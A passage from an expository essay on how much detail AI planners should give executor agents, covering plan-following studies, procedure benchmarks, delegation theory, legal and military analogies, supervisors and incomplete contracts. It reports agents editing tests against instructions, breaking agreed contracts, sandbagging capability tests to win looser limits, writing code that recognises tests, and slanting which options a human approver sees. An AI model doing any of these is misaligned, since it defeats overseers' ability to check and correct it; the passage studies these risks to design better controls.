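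The best format depended on the executor. Qwen 2.5-VL did better with checklists than with numbered lists for all three planners, while GPT-4.1-mini often did better with paragraphs. But the differences were small. In Qwen's best case, it solved 12 tasks at least once with checklists and 8 with numbered lists.

The experiment mostly compared different ways of presenting coarse plans, not different levels of detail, because the instructions for numbered lists ruled out over-specified actions such as individual mouse clicks. Zambrano and colleagues do remark that low-level plans can limit an executor, which sometimes failed because its plan required it to look for exact words or sections of a page. They base this on failures among 14 easy tasks, where three models each followed their own plans and ten of the twelve combinations of model and format succeeded in every run. The remark is plausible,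 but it rests on very few failures, and nobody tested whether the same executor would succeed with coarser plans.

### More steps on live websites

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared plans of different lengths for 104 tasks on live websites. Plans based on the stages that human experts had marked as essential averaged 3.0 steps. GPT-5-nano's plans for the same tasks averaged 5.5 steps in plain English and 4.4 in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems.

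With GPT-5-nano as the executor, the short human plans worked best, the PDDL plans did almost as well, and the long English plans did worst. The plans also differed in content, so these results do not show that detail was harmful. About 29 percent of the steps in the English plans matched nothing in the human plans, compared with 15 percent in the PDDL plans.

One English plan was for finding a men's size Large winter coat on clearance. Its steps were to open the men's category, go to the coats section, and filter by size, clearance and cold weather. A shop may have none of these filters, or may list clearance items on a separate page. The extra steps specify how to search the site, but they are based on the planner's guesses about how the site works.

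When the executor could not complete a step, splitting it made it executable 68 percent of the time in English and 73 percent in PDDL. But splitting a step that was already compact could make it harder to carry out. Aghzal and colleagues also let the planner revise its plan once after the executor had tried it. Success rates rose substantially even though the new plans were less like the human ones, so learning how the website worked seems to have been useful in itself.

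Even with the human plans, the executor completed only 38.5 percent of plans and 36.4 percent of tasks. GPT-5-nano also judged these outcomes. In samples of 50, its judgments matched the researchers' on 82 percent of steps and 86 percent of final results, so the figures are approximate.

In many of the failures, the executor had no real choice to make. In one task about the theme park company Six Flags, it had to select "Great Escape Park" from a menu and failed three times, although only one option was correct. In another case, it had to filter by the safety department, but clicked a button labelled "Safety" that led to a page about the company's safety practices. About a third of the executor's actions changed nothing on the page. A stronger executor would probably have done better with the same plans, but that would not show that the plans had left it decisions to make.

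### Plans that agents do not follow

A detailed plan can remove choices from its executor only if the executor follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models followed plans they had written themselves. The models wrote plans for simulated household tasks, software repairs and two sets of website tasks. Each model then chose its actions one at a time, with its plan still in view. A program checked whether it had carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

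The agents kept to their plans in only 12 to 45 percent of runs on the household tasks, the repairs and one of the website sets, depending on the model and the tasks, and in 42 to 68 percent on the other website set. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan gives an agent more chances to miss a step. An agent that carries out each step 80 percent of the time would complete 41 percent of four-step plans and 21 percent of seven-step ones.

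These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with two human reviewers was 0.31 and 0.34, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce a plan by working through its steps in order. The table compares these executors' success rates with those of the agents that were only shown the plan.

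| Tasks | Model | Plan in view | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| Household | Qwen3.6 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| Household | Gemma 4 | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| Software repairs | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Software repairs | Qwen3.6 | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Software repairs | Gemma 4 | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |

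Enforcing a fixed plan helped in all six cases, though by only about one point in two of them. Outside these cases, it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate on one set of website tasks from 47.2 to 37.2 percent. Revising the plan after each step worked better than keeping it fixed on the household tasks, but not on most of the repairs. Even the enforced plans set only the order of the steps, so the models still had to decide how to carry out each one.

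Oota and colleagues had another model rate the quality of the household plans, but the ratings barely predicted success. The correlation was never above 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. A highly rated plan may therefore be little better for its executor than a poorly rated one.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied the plan while keeping the executor the same. They analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to repair software. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the change. Other runs left out a stage, added one, changed the order or used no plan.

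Removing one stage from the plan generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. Some of this difference was due to DeepSeek-R1, which often broke down and wrote its commands in the wrong format. Without a plan, the models followed routines they had learned in training, which resembled the standard plan to varying degrees. These routines could override the planner's choices. When the plan put changing the code before reproducing the fault, the model Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the fault first.

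Without a plan, each model also repaired between 11 and 34 programs that it had failed to repair with the standard plan. Some of these differences were due to chance. In other cases, the model had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the fault, but wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the program to satisfy it. The instruction was sound, but the model was not skilled enough to carry it out.

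Repeating the plan every five steps improved all four models' results without adding any detail. These experiments changed which stages the plan listed but not how much detail it gave about each one, so they don't show how a more detailed version of the same four stages would have affected the results.

Agents also follow written instructions unevenly in real software projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines 268 public projects that keep a file of instructions for AI agents. The researchers could check 2,053 of these instructions against the changes the agents made. Average compliance was 59.8 percent, but many instructions were always followed and many never were. Adding an instruction that agents never follow makes a plan longer without changing what the executor does.

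### Standard operating procedures

Companies have long written detailed plans, called standard operating procedures (SOPs), for their staff. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *SOP-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents follow these procedures. A Texas clinic's procedure for registering patients has two steps for verifying insurance, but doesn't explain how to verify it or why staff should do so twice. Experienced staff probably know. The researchers report that such gaps are common in industry.

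Nandi and colleagues used a language model, supervised by experts, to write procedures for ten kinds of work, such as classifying dangerous goods and admitting patients. A step could be vague because the model lacked information. In one example, the model wrote an instruction to calculate a patient's smoking risk using the "preferred methodology". Once it had a description of the data, it named the three categories to use: never, former and current smokers.

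In the first version of the test, which had more than 1,800 tasks, two types of agent averaged success rates of 27 and 48 percent. Later models did better on an expanded version. *One Step at a Time* (2026) quotes success rates of 72.4 percent for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3 percent for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so newer models were not always better at following procedures.

*One Step at a Time* also proposes that the main obstacle is how specific the instructions are, not how complex the procedure is. It further proposes that how a system delivers instructions affects how faithfully a model follows them, even when they are specific. Testing the first idea means rewriting the same procedure at several levels of detail for the same executor. The second needs a separate test, because an agent that receives one step at a time might do better without any extra detail, as the repair agents did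 when they received reminders.

The available tools also matter. When Nandi and colleagues gave agents many more tools than a task required, the agents called a wrong one nearly every time. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate test with almost the same name, measures the effect of removing unnecessary tools in settings such as banks, libraries and healthcare. GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the tests with the full set of tools and 79 percent with only the tools each task required. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 32 to 67 percent. These are older models, and newer ones may be less affected by extra tools. The shorter list also showed the agents which tools the task needed, which someone had to work out beforehand.

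## Limiting the executor's options instead of adding detail

A planner can narrow an executor's choices without adding steps by leaving a step coarse and ruling out unacceptable ways of carrying it out. For the clinic, the planner could write "secure funding" and add that the executor may not take on more than 500,000 of debt or make any commitment longer than a year. It could also require the founder to sign every contract. For the software release, it could keep "fix the failing tests" and make the test files read-only.

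A few limits can remove many refinements. With five lenders, three possible forecasts and two kinds of security, the founder's bank loan had thirty refinements. If the planner forbids using the founder's house as security, fifteen remain. If an accountant must also approve the forecast, and would approve only one of the three, five remain, one for each lender. The planner could also name the lender, but it would have to choose before any lender had made an offer, whereas the executor can compare the actual offers.

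### How much freedom to give a biased executor

Economists call this problem delegation. One party has to make a decision but lacks some information, and another has the information but wants something slightly different. The first can't pay the second for choosing well, and can only decide which options to allow. Bengt Holmström began the formal study of delegation in the 1970s and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*.

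Suppose the clinic needs to borrow an amount θ between 0 and 1 million, with every amount equally likely. The executor will learn θ from the builders, but the planner has to write the plan first. The executor always wants to borrow 0.2 million more than the clinic needs. If it borrows a, the founder's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If the planner fixes the loan in advance, the best amount is 0.5, and the average loss is

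∫₀¹ (0.5 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If the executor is free to borrow any amount, it always borrows 0.2 too much, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. The founder gains more from the executor's knowledge than they lose from its bias.

The planner can do better still by capping the loan at 0.8. When θ is at most 0.6, the executor borrows θ + 0.2 as before. These cases make up 60 percent of the total and contribute 0.6 · 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When θ is above 0.6, the executor wants more than 0.8 but has to stop there, so its error ranges from 0.2 too much to 0.2 too little. These cases contribute

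∫ (0.8 − θ)² dθ, from θ = 0.6 to θ = 1, which is 2 · 0.2³/3 ≈ 0.005.

The total is about 0.029.

For a bias b and a cap c that is at least as large as b, the same steps give an average loss of

b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

Its derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a more intuitive condition. The best cap is the amount the planner would choose if it knew only that the executor had reached the cap. With a bias of 0.2, the executor reaches a cap of 0.8 when θ is between 0.6 and 1, and the planner would then choose the middle of that range, which is 0.8.

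| Executor's bias | Best cap | Loss if the planner fixes 0.5 | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.5, the executor wants at least 0.5 even when the clinic needs nothing, so a cap of 0.5 acts as a fixed instruction to borrow exactly that amount. With a larger bias b, any cap up to b also fixes the amount, and 0.5 is the best amount to fix. Raising the cap c above b increases the loss, because 1 − c is smaller than b. So once the bias reaches 0.5, the planner loses nothing by making the decision itself. Full freedom becomes worse than a fixed amount at a much smaller bias, about 0.29.

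Holmström proved that no more complicated set of permitted amounts would do better than a cap in this example. His result depends on θ being able to take any value in the range. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) show in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that when only a few values are possible, the planner should also forbid some options in the middle. If the clinic needs either 0 or 1 million, the planner can allow only those two amounts. An executor with a bias of 0.2 wants 0.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so it picks 0 and 1 respectively, and the founder loses nothing. If the planner allowed everything in between, the executor would borrow 0.2 when the clinic needed nothing. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge who stops a jury from compromising on a lesser charge that the evidence doesn't support.

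The executor in the loan example also learns θ without effort, whereas Ball and Gao studied executors that have to work for their information. An executor with little freedom has little reason to investigate, since the answer would hardly change what it can do. If its bias is small, the planner does best to forbid a range of amounts around the one the executor would choose without investigating, so that an executor that stays ignorant has to pick an amount it likes less.

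### When the planner doesn't know the bias

A planner that is unsure of the executor's bias should use a slightly tighter cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, its average square is 0.05, so the best single cap is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78. If the bias were known to be 0.2, the best cap would be 0.8. The planner might instead offer several sets of limits and let the executor pick one. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a single cap for every executor is best if the planner's losses rise steeply enough with the size of the error.

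*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the model to AI agents, where a cap might limit spending, tool use or authority to act. AI companies test how capable a system is before deciding what to let it do. A capable system can fail such a test on purpose, but a weak one can't fake a pass. If more capable systems are also more biased, the ideal cap gets tighter as capability rises, so a capable system can get a looser cap by underperforming. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is then no better than giving every system the same cap. If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as if the company already knew each system's capability and bias.

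These results concern decisions on a single scale, such as the size of a loan. The choice between a bank and an investor has no such scale, so a planner can't derive a limit for it in the same way. But the executor's freedom should still depend on the kind of decision. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), it can be rational to hand particular kinds of problem to an agent with moderately different values if it knows more or can do more, but handing it every decision requires nearly identical values.

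### Rules and standards

Lawmakers also have to decide how much to settle in advance. A rule might forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, while a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed and leave drivers and courts to decide what is excessive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and courts giving a standard its content afterwards.

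A rule takes more work to write, but the lawmaker does that work only once. A standard is cheap to write, but everyone who applies it has to work out what it requires. If writing a rule takes W hours, and each case takes s hours under the standard and r hours under the rule, then the rule saves time over N cases if

N · (s − r) > W.

Suppose a programmer would need 9 hours to read the tax rules and write down how the shop's program should round. If an executor would spend an hour on each rounding problem without this rule and six minutes with it, the rule will have saved as much time as it took to produce after ten problems. A precise rule for choosing a funder is harder to justify for a single clinic, but it might be worthwhile for a charity that opens a hundred.

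Precise rules also forbid some good choices and allow some bad ones. A ban on debt above 500,000 rules out an interest-free loan of 600,000 but permits a ruinous one of 400,000. "Borrow only on terms the clinic can afford" would separate the two correctly, but only if the executor judges well what the clinic can afford.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A debt limit and a forty-page lending policy are both rules because their content is decided in advance, although the policy is far more detailed. A planner can therefore settle a matter in advance with one short limit.

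### Military orders

Armies often combine a standard with a few rules. In the nineteenth century, Prussian commanders such as Helmuth von Moltke gave their officers a task and its purpose but let them choose the method, because a distant headquarters could not keep up with events. In the modern version, described in the US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), an order states the commander's intent, which is the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. The order also sets limits, such as boundaries that a unit may not cross without permission.

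Suppose a unit has orders to take a bridge so that supplies can cross the river by dawn. If it finds the bridge destroyed but a shallow crossing nearby, it can take the crossing instead. A unit told only to take the bridge might spend the night guarding the destroyed bridge. The clinic's planner could similarly write "secure funding so that the clinic can treat people who cannot pay", and keep the limits on debt and signatures. An executor that understood this purpose would reject a contract with a high minimum charge per visit, even though none of the limits prohibits one.

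The manual allows this freedom only if subordinates are competent, commanders and subordinates trust one another and understand the situation in the same way, and commanders accept some risk. Officers acquire much of this through years of shared training, which gives even ordinary words fixed meanings. In the US Army, for example, to "secure" a place means to prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying it.

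An AI planner and its executor may have no such common background. If the planner can't tell whether its executor wants the money or the clinic, stating the purpose is still useful, but the planner has to rely more on limiting the executor's options.

### The least restrictive supervisor

Limits can also be stricter than necessary. *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, 2017) develops a way to avoid this, using an idea from the control of industrial systems. A supervisor is a program that tracks an agent's past actions and blocks some of its next ones to enforce a specification. It is "maximally permissive" if it prevents violations while leaving the agent as much freedom as possible.

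A supervisor can't block everything, so it has to block some harmless actions because of what might follow them. For example, it can't stop a bank from approving a loan, but it can stop the clinic's executor from applying for one.

Suppose three lenders offer loans of 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000, and each pays out as soon as it approves an application. The specification caps total debt at 500,000. The executor could apply to any of eight combinations of lenders, including none, and only applying to all three could break the limit. A maximally permissive supervisor allows the other seven, and it lets the executor make a third application if either of the first two is refused. A rule that allowed only one application would also keep the debt below the limit, but it would permit only four of the eight combinations.

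If the founder has to sign before any lender pays, the supervisor can let the executor apply to all three lenders and block only a signature that would take the debt over the limit. Requiring a signature gives the executor more freedom because the supervisor can intervene at a later step.

Making test files read-only is simple, but it prohibits more than necessary. If the tax rules require 2.36 and the shop's test expects 2.35, the correct repair is to change the test, which the executor cannot do. A less restrictive rule would let the executor propose test changes for a programmer to approve.

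For complex agents, Banihashemi first finds a maximally permissive supervisor for a high-level description of the agent's behaviour. A second supervisor then controls how the agent carries out each permitted high-level action. It can do this step by step while the agent works, so nobody has to list all the refinements in advance. Someone must still supply a correct model of what the agent can do, and the guarantee covers only the specification, so an executor required to keep the clinic's debt below 500,000 could comply by never applying for a loan.

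### Incomplete contracts

A full specification is hard to write for the same reason as a complete contract, which would have to state what each party must do and what it receives in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Although it looks complete, it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

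People leave such gaps because they fail to think of a situation, decide that writing a term for it isn't worth the trouble, or know that no court could check whether it had occurred. They may also leave a matter open because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions that score AI systems' behaviour during training are incomplete for similar reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose developers can't list every input a model will receive or specify the right output for each.

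Prohibitions have the same gaps as instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and the worker expects blame or a bill for breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems would need to predict what a community would condemn. They do not think a fixed set of built-in values would solve the problem, since people might gladly sacrifice a vase to deliver urgent medical equipment.

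Language models can now supply many implied terms. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. One dispute was over whether a booking agency still earned its commission after a musician's injury forced a concert to be cancelled. Members of the public answered correctly 55 percent of the time, lawyers 59 percent and six language models 88 percent. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts.

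The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. A planner can therefore probably omit a ban on deceiving the bank more safely than a requirement to treat patients who cannot pay, because most businesses have no such requirement. The models' inferences also had gaps. In a dispute over surplus bottles, they usually worked out that the buyer had to pay, but none of the 84 runs that got this right chose the correct price.

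An executor may understand a limit, whether written or implied, and still not respect it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents broke contracts they had agreed to when it was convenient. Many of the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested edited tests despite explicit instructions not to. Making the test files read-only would have prevented those edits. Likewise, the founder can tell the clinic's bank to reject any agreement without the founder's signature, which is more reliable than asking the executor not to sign.

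### Permitted routes that nobody considered

Even a limit that the executor cannot break may leave a bad option open:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No debt above 500,000 | Several large loans at once | Selling a share of the clinic's future income for cash |
| No commitment longer than a year | A ten-year loan | A one-year loan that the clinic can repay only by borrowing again |
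| The founder signs every contract | Binding the clinic without the founder's knowledge | Showing the founder only the offers that the executor prefers |
| Test files are read-only | Deleting or editing tests | Writing code that recognises the tests |

A more capable executor will find more of these routes because it knows how to do more. The planner can reduce this risk by listing what the executor may do instead of what it may not. If the executor can only submit standard loan applications to three named banks, learning that future income can be sold gives it no new option. But it also can't accept a grant that nobody thought to list.

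A limit on a quantity can cover methods that nobody foresaw, if someone measures the right quantity. A cap on all the money the clinic may have to pay out next year would cover loans, leases and sales of future income. It would not cover a promise to turn away poor patients, because that costs the clinic no money.

The planner can also weaken the executor's incentive to game its target. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research by Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, a planner could ask the executor to explain the cause of each failing test and propose a repair, instead of judging it by how many tests pass. An executor that optimises its target would then have less reason to try to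 get around the read-only files.

Limits can also affect how people write instructions. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that any guardrail that blocks the action honest instructions would have produced, but leaves that action available through some other wording, gives users a reason to lie. Suppose the clinic needs 600,000 and its executor refuses to arrange a loan that large, but would arrange two loans of 300,000 for what it believes are separate projects. The planner then has a reason to misdescribe the job. If the executor's software blocks both arrangements, the planner gains nothing by lying, but the clinic can't get the money it needs.

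### Asking the planner or a person

Letting an executor ask what to do when it reaches a limit can keep it from looking for a way around that limit. GPT-5, for example, took far fewer shortcuts on impossible repairs when it could hand the task to a person. But every question returns part of the work to whoever answers it, and that person may first have to learn what the executor already knows.

In the loan example, suppose the executor must ask the founder before borrowing more than 0.8 million, and the founder then finds out exactly how much the clinic needs. This would happen in 40 percent of cases. Even if it cost nothing, the average loss would fall only from 0.029 to 0.024, because in the other 60 percent the executor wants an amount within the cap and borrows 0.2 million too much without asking. A lower cap would prevent more of these errors but lead to more questions. With a cap of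 0.2 million, the executor would ask practically every time, and the founder would have to work out the amount of nearly every loan.

Requiring a signature has a related weakness. The founder can formally refuse a loan, but may know only what the executor has reported about it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that chooses which options to present and how to describe them can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to approve the result. An executor that prefers the investor could show the founder the investor's offer beside two much worse ones. To judge that offer properly, the founder would need to see the offers the executor left out, or have someone else look for alternatives.

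Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask might also reveal something about its aims. Human intervention interferes more with a system's aims if they differ from the human's, so a badly aligned system should be more reluctant to ask. They also note that a system could cheat by asking many questions about matters on which it agrees with the human. For example, an executor could ask the founder many questions about the format of the application and none about the investor's terms. The founder would therefore have to compare the decisions the executor asked about with those it made alone.
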